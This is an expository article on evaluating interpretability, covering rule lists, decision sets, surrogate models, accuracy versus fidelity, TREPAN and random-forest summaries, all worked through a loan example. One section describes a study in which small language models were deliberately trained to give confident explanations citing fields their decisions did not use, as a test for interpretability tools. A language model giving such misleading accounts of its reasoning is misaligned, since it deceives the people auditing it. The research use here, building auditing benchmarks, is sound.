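# Evaluating interpretability: predictive performance, rule comprehensibility and the effectiveness of visualisations

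## Rule models, surrogates and what it means to understand them

Interpretability is the degree to which a given group of people can understand how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. Researchers evaluate it by measuring how well a model or an explanation of it predicts, how simple its rules are, and how well people perform when they read it.

The field has never settled on a stricter definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and complained that most evaluation rested on "you'll know it when you see it". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, still found no rigorous definition of an interpretable model and thought a widely accepted one was unlikely. A claim that a model is interpretable therefore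 means little unless the writer states who is supposed to understand the model and what test they passed.

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, a model needs no explanation if its mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that it works, as with sorting post by postal code. They attribute the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that the designers cannot write down everything they want from the system. They separate this from uncertainty, which statistics can quantify. A lender, for instance, may want a fair model but be unable to list in advance every form that unfairness could take. People then have to judge the model's reasons.

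### Classifiers and the forms people can read

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which assign a case, such as a loan applicant, to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" and "reject". A classifier uses features, which are recorded facts about the case like income, savings and missed payments. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write the classifier as a function κ from feature space (every possible combination of feature values) to the set of classes. Feature space includes applicants nobody has seen yet, so a statement about the model covers more cases than a statement about the data.

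Many accurate classifiers are black boxes, too complex or too hidden for anyone to read directly. Deep neural networks are the usual example. Simple models can also become complex when combined. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) classes a single decision tree as transparent, but finds that a combination of many trees loses every transparent property.

Rule models are the main readable alternative. A rule has an IF part, made of one or more conditions, and a THEN part, which gives the class. A condition, also called a literal or a predicate, is a test on one feature, such as "income is high". Suppose a lender judges 100 applicants by three rules. For each applicant, the lender reads the rules from the top, stops at the first one the applicant matches, and approves the applicant if none match.

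| Rule | Decision | Applicants who match | Applicants decided at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: high income and no missed payments | approve | 40 | 40 |
| R2: long employment, savings and low debt | approve | 35 | 25 |
| R3: two or more missed payments | reject | 20 | 15 |
| Default: no rule matches | approve | 20 | 20 |

Ten applicants match both R1 and R2, and five match both R2 and R3. Nobody matches both R1 and R3, because they require different numbers of missed payments. So 40 + 35 + 20 − 10 − 5 = 80 applicants match at least one rule, and the default applies to the other 20. The lender approves 85 people and rejects 15. A rule's coverage is the share of cases that match its conditions, which is 40% for R1, 35% for R2 and 20% for R3. Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Decision Rules* that the THEN part doesn't affect coverage.

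Rules ordered this way form a rule list, or decision list. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) defines one as a sequence of pairs, each with a group of conditions and a class, where the last group is empty so that every case gets an answer. Ordering shortens the text, but readers can mistake a rule for a complete statement when it depends on the rules before it. R3, for example, means "two or more missed payments, and neither R1 nor R2 applies". Five of the 20 applicants who match R3 are approved.

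A rule set, or decision set, has no order. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) traces the form to 1991, when it appeared as an unordered variant of the decision list. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) makes the best-known case for it, which is that each rule applies independently, so a reader can take one rule at a time. But when two rules conflict, there is no order to decide between them. The five applicants who match both R2 and R3, for example, qualify for both approval and rejection. Molnar describes one solution, which is to have the rules vote, perhaps weighted by their accuracy. But ranking the rules reintroduces an order, and the reader again needs to know more than the rule they are reading.

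The lender could instead rewrite the rules so that no conflict can occur:

- IF two or more missed payments AND short employment, THEN reject.
- IF two or more missed payments AND no savings, THEN reject.
- IF two or more missed payments AND debt that is not low, THEN reject.
- Otherwise approve.

These rules give every applicant the same decision as the list does, and each is true on its own. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) makes the same kind of translation, from a decision list to an equivalent decision set. Because the rewritten loan rules don't rely on order, they mention missed payments three times.

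A decision tree arranges conditions as a branching series of questions, and each path from the first question to an end point is one rule. The loan rules need only a small tree, whose first question is whether the applicant has two or more missed payments. The tree approves the 80 applicants with fewer. It then tests the other 20 on employment, savings and debt in turn, approving the five who pass all three and rejecting the other 15. A decision table holds the same content in a grid, with a column for each feature and a row for each combination of values. Merging rows with the same outcome reduces the loan table to five rows.

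Income no longer appears in either. R1 changes no decision in the original list, because everyone it approves would otherwise be approved by R2 or the default. Few people would notice this from the list, even though every rule is visible. Experiments are needed to determine which form is easiest to read. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a visual display for rule lists, reported no consensus in favour of trees. Size affects interpretability in every form. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) write in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* that nobody would find a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as a tree of five.

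### The model itself, or an imitation of it

Rules like the lender's are the model if the lender uses them to make its decisions. But a neural network may make the decisions instead, with an analyst fitting the rules to its outputs so that people have something to read. The rules are then a surrogate model. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, trace the surrogate idea to Craven and Shavlik's work on intelligible descriptions of neural networks, and point out that rules have much the same structure in both uses. A reader cannot tell from the rules alone whether they are the model or a surrogate.

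The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, a discussion of car-insurance pricing, breaks the construction into three steps:

1. Train the black box on the original data.
2. Take a new dataset and record the black box's predictions on it.
3. Train a readable model on that dataset, using the recorded predictions as the target.

A surrogate for a loan model is trained on the black box's predictions rather than on records of who repaid, so it should reproduce the black box's mistakes too. Training it requires no access to the black box's inner workings, so the method suits almost any classifier. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, treat every model as an unknown box and train a decision tree to replicate its predictions. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) use several compact decision sets, each describing the black box in one well-defined region of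 feature space.

Some methods extract rules from the black box's own components. *An Explainable Hybrid Machine Learning Approach Based on MPSO-XGBoost* (2026), which predicts pest density in almond orchards, derives IF–THEN rules from the many decision trees that make up an XGBoost classifier. It also tests methods that learn readable rules from the start, which reached accuracies between 70.46% and 74.41%, compared with 77.33% for a small neural network. Such gaps are the usual reason for keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, but they don't always occur. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* quotes Cynthia Rudin, who calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

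Rudin also objects to surrogates because an explanation fitted afterwards can misrepresent the original model in parts of feature space. If the three loan rules imitate a neural network, their 15 rejections are only a prediction about the network, which may reject 18 people or a different 15. Unlike a readable model, a surrogate therefore needs to be checked for fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the model it explains.

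### Explaining the whole model or one decision

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application in Doshi-Velez and Kim's example. They expect global explanations to be useful for science and for finding bias, and local ones to be useful to people who need a justification. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Interpretability requirements* similarly divides explanations by audience, with developers mostly needing global ones to help them design the system and end-users needing local ones.

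The surrogates described so far are mostly global. To build a local one, an analyst takes one applicant's case, varies its features slightly, records the black box's output for each variation, and fits a simple model to those outputs. This model describes how the black box behaves near that case, but may not be accurate for other applicants.

With a readable model, it might seem that the local explanation comes free: find the rule that applied and read it out. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev dispute this. They ask for a set of features that is sufficient, meaning that once those features are fixed at the applicant's values the prediction cannot change, whatever the other features are. In symbols, for an applicant with values v and prediction c, a set X is sufficient if

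κ(x) = c for every x in feature space with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X.

They call a set of features an abductive explanation if it is enough to settle the prediction and no feature can be dropped without losing this property. They show that two of the five features in a decision tree for tic-tac-toe are enough to settle the prediction for one position. They argue that a path through a tree can contain any amount of redundant material, and that people will mostly fail to trim it by eye.

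The loan list supports them on a small scale, since its rules can give either more conditions than needed or too few. An applicant approved under R1 would hear "high income and no missed payments", though the second condition is sufficient alone. A rejected applicant would hear "two or more missed payments", which is not sufficient, because five people with that record got their loans. If this applicant has long employment and low debt but no savings, the full reason is the missed payments together with the lack of savings. That explanation is also more useful to the applicant, who could change the outcome by saving.

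Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that decision trees can hardly count as interpretable if succinct explanations are the measure. The conclusion depends on that measure, because someone who only wants to know what the model will do with the next applicant can follow a redundant path and still get the right answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they already know. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still want to keep readable models, partly because a computer can work out the minimal explanations efficiently. Their argument does establish that having access to every rule is different from understanding the decisions, so understanding needs to be tested separately.

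### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such tests by how close they come to actual use.

**Application-grounded evaluation** tests explanations with real users on a real task. Ward's example is software that marks fractures in X-rays, which radiologists would try in their own work. Evaluators measure success at the task itself, such as errors found or discrimination avoided, and compare it with how much a human-written explanation would have helped. This type of evaluation provides the strongest evidence, but it is rare. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, reports that researchers in that field seldom do it because it takes so much time and each study is tied to one application.

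**Human-grounded evaluation** tests explanations with people on simplified tasks. Lay volunteers can replace the radiologists, which makes studies cheaper and larger. Researchers might ask them to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (a simulation task), or to say what would have to change for the output to change. These tasks depend on the explanation alone. Narayanan and colleagues contrast them with tasks that also require knowledge of the world, such as noticing when a system is about to make a mistake. They say the second kind is what "we care about" in the end, but is harder to test because participants have different knowledge and their trust can shift independently of the system's accuracy.

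**Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. In Ward's example, a shallower tree scores better as long as it still predicts well. Such a score takes little effort to compute and is repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the formula.

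Measures of prediction and simplicity belong on this last level because neither needs readers. Accuracy requires only data and correct answers, and a program can count rules and conditions. The neural NLP survey uses the term "functionally-grounded" for the question of how well an explanation reflects its model, which is fidelity. Tests of how people perform with an explanation are usually human-grounded, but they become application-grounded when, for example, loan officers use the rules on live applications.

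Researchers do not yet know which formulas track human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim list this among the open problems of the field and propose building a large grid with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people performed a task with a given method, such as how well a tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia in a certain group of patients. Researchers could then use statistical methods to search the grid for the underlying factors that make an explanation work, such as the time available to the reader or the number of separate ideas in the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that filling the grid would be expensive, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. In the meantime, they ask researchers to claim only what they have tested. For example, a team that has only counted the conditions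 in its loan rules may say that they are shorter than a rival's, but it would need to test the rules with loan officers before claiming that they help officers catch more wrongful rejections.

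## Predictive accuracy and fidelity to the explained model

Accuracy is how well an explanation's predictions match what happened, and fidelity is how well they match the black box's outputs. Suppose a neural network makes the lender's decisions and the three loan rules are its surrogate. To measure accuracy, the lender has to know who repays, including applicants the network or the rules would reject. We therefore assume that the 100 applications date from a time when the lender approved everyone, and that 80 applicants repaid and 20 defaulted. The table groups them by what the network and the rules would have decided.

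| Network | Rules | Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | 75 | 71 | 4 |
| reject | reject | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| approve | reject | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| reject | approve | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 20 |

### Accuracy, precision, recall and area under the curve

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. An approval is correct if the applicant repaid, and a rejection is correct if the applicant defaulted. Of 100 applicants, the network correctly classifies 75 who repaid and 15 who defaulted, so its accuracy is 90%. The rules correctly classify 74 who repaid and 9 who defaulted, so their accuracy is 83%.

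A lender who approved everyone would be right 80% of the time, so the rules add only three points to a policy that uses no information at all. Accuracy hides this because most applicants repay. Precision and recall deal with one class at a time. For defaults, precision is the share of rejected applicants who really defaulted, and recall is the share of defaulters whom the model rejected. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. With TP for true positives (defaulters rejected), FP for false positives (repayers rejected) and FN for false negatives (defaulters approved):

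precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The rules reject 9 defaulters and 6 repayers, and approve 11 defaulters. Their F1 score for defaults is therefore 18/35, or 0.51. Their F1 score for repayments is 0.90, so an F1 score means little unless the writer names the class. Macro-F1 removes the need to choose a class by averaging the F1 scores of all classes, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones.

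| Score | Network | Rules | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| Precision for defaults | 75% | 60% | none (no rejections) |
| Recall for defaults | 75% | 45% | 0% |
| F1 for defaults | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

Many classifiers produce a risk score, which the lender turns into a decision by choosing a cut-off. A stricter cut-off rejects more defaulters but also more people who would have repaid. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of defaulters rejected against the share of repayers rejected at every possible cut-off. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking by chance.

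The loan rules give only two scores, "approve" and "reject", so they tie on many of the 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. They rank 666 pairs correctly and 66 incorrectly, and tie on the other 868. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives an AUC of (666 + 434)/1,600, or 0.69. Rules with few distinct outputs are at a disadvantage on this measure, because a network with a finely graded score can separate cases that the rules score the same.

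All these scores should come from cases outside the training data, usually a held-out test set. In tenfold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set.

### Fidelity and its baseline

Fidelity uses the same arithmetic but compares the rules' decisions with the network's instead of with whether applicants repaid. The network and the rules approve the same 75 applicants and reject the same 10, so they agree on 85 of 100 and fidelity is 85%.

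Fidelity has the same baseline problem. The network approves 80 of the 100 applicants, so the single rule "always approve" has a fidelity of 80% but explains nothing. Of the 20 applicants the network rejects, the rules reject only 10, so fidelity in this group is 50%. Rejected applicants are the people most likely to ask for an explanation, but the rules approve half of them and so cannot explain why the network rejected them.

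Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If the network approved 80% of applicants and the rules approved 85%, independently of each other, both would approve 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% and both would reject 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. Chance alone would produce 71% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

(0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

The rule "always approve" has a kappa of 0. Reporting fidelity for each class alongside the overall figure gives readers much the same warning, in a form they can check more easily.

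A fidelity of 85% means that the rules agree with the network on 85 of the 100 applicants. With only two classes, the rules are right whenever they agree with a correct network or disagree with a wrong one. The network is right on 79 of the 85 agreements and 11 of the 15 disagreements. It is wrong on the other 4 disagreements, so the rules are right on 79 + 4 = 83 applicants, an accuracy of 83%.

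Other arrangements were possible. The network makes 10 mistakes in all. Call d the number of those mistakes that fall among the disagreements. The rules are right on these d cases, and also on the agreements where the network is right, which number 85 − (10 − d). In total they are right on

85 − (10 − d) + d = 75 + 2d.

Since d can range from 0 to 10, the rules' accuracy can range from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if every departure from the network is an error, and 95% if the rules correct all 10 of the network's mistakes and add 5 of their own. More generally, if there are two classes and a surrogate has fidelity F to a black box with accuracy A, the surrogate's accuracy lies between |A + F − 1| and 1 − |A − F|. The two accuracies have to match only when fidelity is 100%.

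Any two models that are each 90% accurate on the same data agree on at least 80% of cases, even if they are otherwise unrelated, because at least one of them is wrong on at most 20 of every 100 cases. A model's high fidelity to an accurate black box is therefore partly a result of its own accuracy.

### The rule-extraction literature of the 1990s

In the 1990s, researchers trying to extract rules from neural networks were already reporting accuracy and fidelity together. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed these attempts in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, believing that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their decisions. According to Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, their framework for judging extracted rules became the prevailing one. It has four criteria: fidelity, accuracy,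 consistency (whether rules from different training sessions classify test cases alike) and comprehensibility, which researchers measured by counting rules and conditions.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, supplied an influential method, TREPAN, and a clear early example of the two scores in use. TREPAN builds a decision tree that imitates a trained network, and it uses the network as an oracle that can classify any case put to it:

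1. The network labels its own training examples, and these labels replace the real outcomes.
2. At each branching point, TREPAN generates extra cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, and the network labels those too. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing a test.
3. TREPAN next expands the part of the tree with the most to gain, which it finds by multiplying the estimated share of cases reaching that point by the estimated share of them that the tree gets wrong about the network.
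4. It stops at a size limit, which was 15 branching points in the experiments, or earlier if the remaining groups each contain almost only one class.

Conventional tree-building algorithms have no equivalent of step 2. They have fewer and fewer examples as they move down the tree, so they often choose the lower tests badly. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data, on four data sets. The table gives percentages on test cases.

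| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. On the heart disease data, the gap was almost 11 percentage points. TREPAN's tests are more elaborate than C4.5's (a test can require, say, any two of three conditions), but another tree algorithm with the same kind of test reached only 74.6% on that data. TREPAN also learns from cases labelled by the network, which probably explains much of the remaining gap, since the heart data set has only 303 real cases.

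The promoter row shows that fidelity and accuracy are only loosely related. TREPAN's tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of cases but was only 3 percentage points less accurate. Because there are two classes, these figures imply that the tree was right in about 40% of the disagreements. The disagreements would hardly matter to someone who wanted a readable classifier, but each is an error in the explanation for someone studying the network.

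Zhou built his argument on this conflict. In his notation h is the correct answer, f_N is the network and f_R is the set of extracted rules:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

When a network gets a test case wrong, rules extracted from it cannot both match its output and give the correct answer, so they lose either fidelity or accuracy. Zhou called this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. In his own work, one configuration of an algorithm gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse. He also noted that several teams had extracted rules that generalised better than the networks they came from. Making such rules 100% faithful to the network would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

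He solved this by separating two goals that the literature had conflated. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate, readable classifier, with the network only as a tool, so he dropped fidelity from the criteria. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to find out how a particular network works, so there he dropped accuracy. Under the latter goal, rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they have corrected mistakes that the reader needed to see.

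The distinction is sound, but the conflict is narrower than the word "dilemma" suggests. Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong, which in the loan example is 10 of 100 applicants. For the other 90, a rule that agrees with the network is also correct. Eleven of the 15 disagreements between the rule and the network are among these 90, so a better surrogate could raise both scores substantially before any trade-off arose. The trade-off matters more when the network is poor or the surrogate already matches it closely.

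### How fidelity depends on the cases

A fidelity score depends on the cases used to measure it, as well as on the model and the explanation. The loan rules agree with the network on 75 of its 80 approvals (94%) and 10 of its 20 rejections (50%), which gives a fidelity of 85%. If the lender tested the rules on a group in which the network approved half the applicants, and the rates of agreement stayed the same, fidelity would fall to 72%. Among wealthy applicants, whom the network nearly always approves, it could exceed 90%.

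Small samples also make fidelity estimates uncertain. If the 100 applicants are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for overall fidelity is roughly 77% to 91%. For the 20 rejections it is 30% to 70%, so the lender knows very little about fidelity in the cases that matter most.

Fidelity scores also depend on where the test cases come from. TREPAN generates its queries by drawing each feature's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. This provides plenty of cases but ignores the links between features, so a similar program for loans might generate a 19-year-old applicant with 25 years of employment. Craven and Shavlik used generated cases to grow their trees but measured fidelity on real test cases, so their percentages describe fidelity on the kind of case the network would ordinarily receive. An auditor looking for strange behaviour on rare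 inputs would want a separate score on generated or deliberately unusual cases, and has no reason to expect the two scores to match.

When the model being explained already consists of rules, it is possible to compare rules with rules and do without a sample. The coherence coefficient does this. It applies when an analyst condenses a large rule model into a few general rules that summarise it. A general rule covers an original rule if each of its conditions contains a condition of the original on the same feature, so that every case matching the original also matches the general rule. It covers the original correctly if both give the same class. The coefficient is

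coherence = original rules covered correctly / original rules covered.

The loan tree has four paths for people with two or more missed payments. Three end in rejection and one in approval. The general rule "IF two or more missed payments, THEN reject" covers all four paths and is correct for three, so its coherence is 0.75. Its fidelity to the tree happens to be 75% as well, because the tree rejects 15 of the 20 applicants the rule covers. If only one of the 20 had followed the path to approval, fidelity would be 95% and coherence would still be 0.75. Coherence gives every path the same weight, whether one applicant takes it or a thousand do. This is useful for finding every exception, but misleading for an analyst who wants to know how often the summary will be wrong.

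A coherence of 1 doesn't guarantee agreement on cases either. Suppose a larger loan model has these rules:

- IF savings are between $1,000 and $2,000 AND debt is low, THEN approve.
- IF savings are between $5,000 and $6,000 AND debt is low, THEN approve.
- IF savings are between $2,000 and $5,000, THEN reject.

An analyst merges the approvals into "IF savings are between $1,000 and $6,000 AND debt is low, THEN approve". The merged rule correctly covers both original approvals. It does not cover the rejection rule, which also applies to people with high debt, so the rejection does not count as an exception. Coherence is therefore 1, even though someone with low debt and savings of $3,000 is now approved instead of rejected. An analyst who uses the coefficient should still check fidelity on a sample of cases.

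### The same outputs for different reasons

Fidelity compares only outputs, so a surrogate can match a model while using different features. Suppose that, in the lender's records, the people with long employment are exactly the people with savings. The network rejects anyone with two or more missed payments and short employment. The surrogate rejects anyone with two or more missed payments and no savings. They agree on every applicant in the records, so fidelity is 100%. But if a rejected applicant relies on the surrogate and builds up savings before applying again, the network will still reject them if their employment is still short and their missed payments still count.

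Testing the surrogate on applicants who have savings but short employment would expose the mistake. Agreement over the whole feature space would rule out this kind of error, but no sample of realistic size comes close to covering that space. Even with full agreement, an explanation's wording could mislead. The original loan list and the loan tree agree on every possible applicant, yet only the list mentions income, which never affects a decision.

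Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, measured the two kinds of agreement separately and on a large scale. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, 500 in this study, each grown on a random sample of the data. They compared 12 methods of turning a forest into something readable:

- Six train a readable model on the forest's predictions. One is a linear regression. OC-CART, CTree and MOB are trees that give a constant prediction at each end point, while GUIDE and SLIM are trees with a small linear formula there.
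- SIRUS, Node Harvest and RuleFit also learn from the forest's predictions, but they produce weighted collections of rules.
- MRT, ART and inTrees use the forest's own trees. MRT picks the tree that is closest on average to all the others, ART builds a new tree as close as possible to the forest, and inTrees collects rules from the paths and arranges the best of them in a rule list.

An ordinary decision tree, which learned from the real outcomes and had no connection with the forest, served as a reference.

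The team ran 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and tested the methods on 67 existing data sets by tenfold cross-validation. For classification tasks, they measured prediction similarity by the share of test cases on which the method and the forest gave different classes (100% minus fidelity). For regression tasks, which involve predicting a number, they used the root mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions. For structural similarity, they compared the variables that each method used with those that the forest's trees used. They also scored predictions of the real outcome, using macro-F1 for classification and, for regression, R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) and a composite score that penalises size. Finally, they recorded run time and the number of splits, conditions or coefficients.

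No method did best on every objective. The table gives the leaders on the 67 data sets.

| Objective | Regression (28 data sets) | Classification (39 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees |
| Agreement with the forest's choice of variables | MRT | MRT |
| Prediction of the real outcome | SLIM | inTrees |
| Small size | ART | ART, with CTree close |

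SLIM was closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 regression data sets. Plain linear regression was among the three closest on 14, though it beat SLIM on only three. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend linear regression where it performs about as well, since one set of coefficients is easier to interpret than a separate formula for each group. MRT's variables best matched the forest's for both kinds of task, but its regression predictions were comparatively far from the forest's.

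The simulations contain clearer examples. One was an exclusive-or problem, in which the outcome depended on how two of 20 variables combined and the other 18 had no direct effect. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but its structural similarity was low. In another, the task was to recognise a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display, with each segment liable to be flipped and 17 irrelevant variables added. The reference tree came closest to the forest's predictions, although it had learned only the same task and nothing from the forest. Its fidelity was a by-product of accuracy, as described above, which is strong evidence against treating high fidelity as proof that an explanation has captured how a model works.

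Because Mairhöfer and colleagues wrote the simulations' formulas themselves or took them from earlier papers, they also knew which variables affected the outcome. In one regression setting, eight variables had an effect and 92 were noise. Node Harvest typically used 87.5% of the effect variables and no noise variables, while the linear regression used all the effect variables and 23.9% of the noise variables. MRT used all 100 variables. It is one of the forest's trees, so it carries over the forest's reliance on noise. Zhou's distinction therefore applies to reasons as well as outputs, because MRT is useful for seeing what the forest does but is a poor guide to what drives the outcome.

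These rankings have several limitations. Only six of the 12 methods ran on classification tasks, because the available software for the others handled only regression or, for SIRUS, only outcomes with two classes. Node Harvest produced results for 13 of the 28 regression data sets. Ranks also don't show how far ahead a winner was, and the team did not tune the methods to each data set, so other settings could change the order. The structural measure is coarse because it compares which variables the models use but not how they use them. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods scored a perfect match because they used both. Two models could match perfectly on this measure even if one predicted approval for people with high debt and the other predicted rejection.

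### Scoring explanations against a planted rule

Explanations of a real black box can't be checked against the model's true reasons, because nobody knows them. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building models whose reasons they had chosen. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to answer yes or no according to a randomly generated decision tree. Each input had ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the tree used between one and four of them. They trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept those that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation cases, which left 720 models across three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film and violating a safety policy.

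The models also differed in whether and how they were trained to explain their answers. A third were trained to add a faithful reason to each answer, a third to add a confident reason based on entirely different fields, and a third were not trained to give reasons. Zhong and colleagues varied this training because of what they call the elicitation confounder. If a model outputs its rule when prompted, a tool that inspects the model's internals can appear to succeed even though prompting would have been enough.

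They put a limit on how much such a tool can add. Let D be the example questions and answers, V the model's verbal explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the examples and the verbal explanation already determine the answer, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds no information about Y.

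In the experiment, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one interpretability method, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. Zhong and colleagues call the share of GPT-4.1's answers that matched the model's "held-out accuracy", but it is fidelity in the sense used here because it compares a rule with a model's outputs. They also computed an F1 score comparing the fields named in the inferred rule with those in the planted tree. If the tree uses debt, savings and missed payments, and the rule mentions debt, savings and income, there are two true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so field F1 is 4/6, or 67%.

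| Information added to the ten examples | Fidelity: no explanation trained | Fidelity: faithful explanations | Fidelity: misleading explanations | Field F1: no explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
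| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Asking the model was the best method when its explanations were faithful, but worse than having no extra information when they were misleading. Gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each field, helped in all three conditions. Relevance patching, a related method that traces the answer back to the fields, also helped in all three and gave the largest gains of any tool. Circuit tracing, which maps connections between a model's internal features, and two other families of tools gave no reliable benefit. The gains in fidelity are modest relative to the 90% confidence intervals, which are about two points either way on each figure.

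Field F1 separates the methods much more clearly than fidelity does. Without trained explanations, relevance patching improved fidelity by 4.7 points and field F1 by 16.8 points over the examples alone. The contrast is greatest for trees that use four fields, where relevance patching raised field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but fidelity only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Both fidelity scores are poor, since always guessing the more common answer could score up to about 60%, so fidelity alone would suggest that the method had found almost nothing. An inferred rule can name the right fields and still predict badly because a four-field tree contains 15 tests, each with its own threshold or category.

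Zhong and colleagues then examined the tools' raw scores to see why most of them failed. In the car scenario, whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores. It accounted for only about 2% for the logit lens, which shows the words a model's intermediate layers point towards, while the identity of the field accounted for 47%. The logit-lens scores mostly reflected whether an input mentioned a field such as colour, regardless of whether that field affected the answer. When used to pick out the fields in the rule, gradients and relevance patching had AUCs above 0.79. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into supposedly meaningful features, had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

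The planted trees are much tidier than anything a language model is likely to learn in ordinary training, and the inputs explicitly name every relevant field. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the model's small size and the use of ten fixed, random examples, where real auditors could choose their own questions. They argue that failure under such easy conditions is more informative. This is reasonable for the tools as used here, with GPT-5.1 reading their output, although a tool could contain information that GPT-5.1 failed to use. The AUC results make this less likely for the sparse autoencoders, because they don't depend on GPT-5.1 and still show no signal.

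## Size, overlap and stability of a rule set

Researchers can measure how simple a set of rules is without knowing whether its predictions are correct. They can count rules and conditions from the rules alone. Measuring coverage and overlap also requires a collection of cases, but not their outcomes.

### Counting rules, conditions and matches

In the formulas below, k is the number of rules and N is the number of cases. The number of cases that match rule r is n(r), the number that match both r and s is n(r, s), and the number that match no rule is n₀. A rule's length is its number of conditions. The last column applies each formula to the three loan rules and the 100 applicants.

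| Measure | Formula | Loan rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | k | 3 |
| Total conditions | sum of the lengths of all rules | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| Mean length | total conditions / k | 2 |
| Maximum length | length of the longest rule | 3 |
| Features used | number of different features in the conditions | 5 |
| Coverage of a rule | n(r) / N | 40%, 35%, 20% |
| Uncovered share | n₀ / N | 20% |
| Average pairwise overlap | sum of n(r, s) / N over all pairs, divided by k(k − 1)/2 | (0.10 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.05 |

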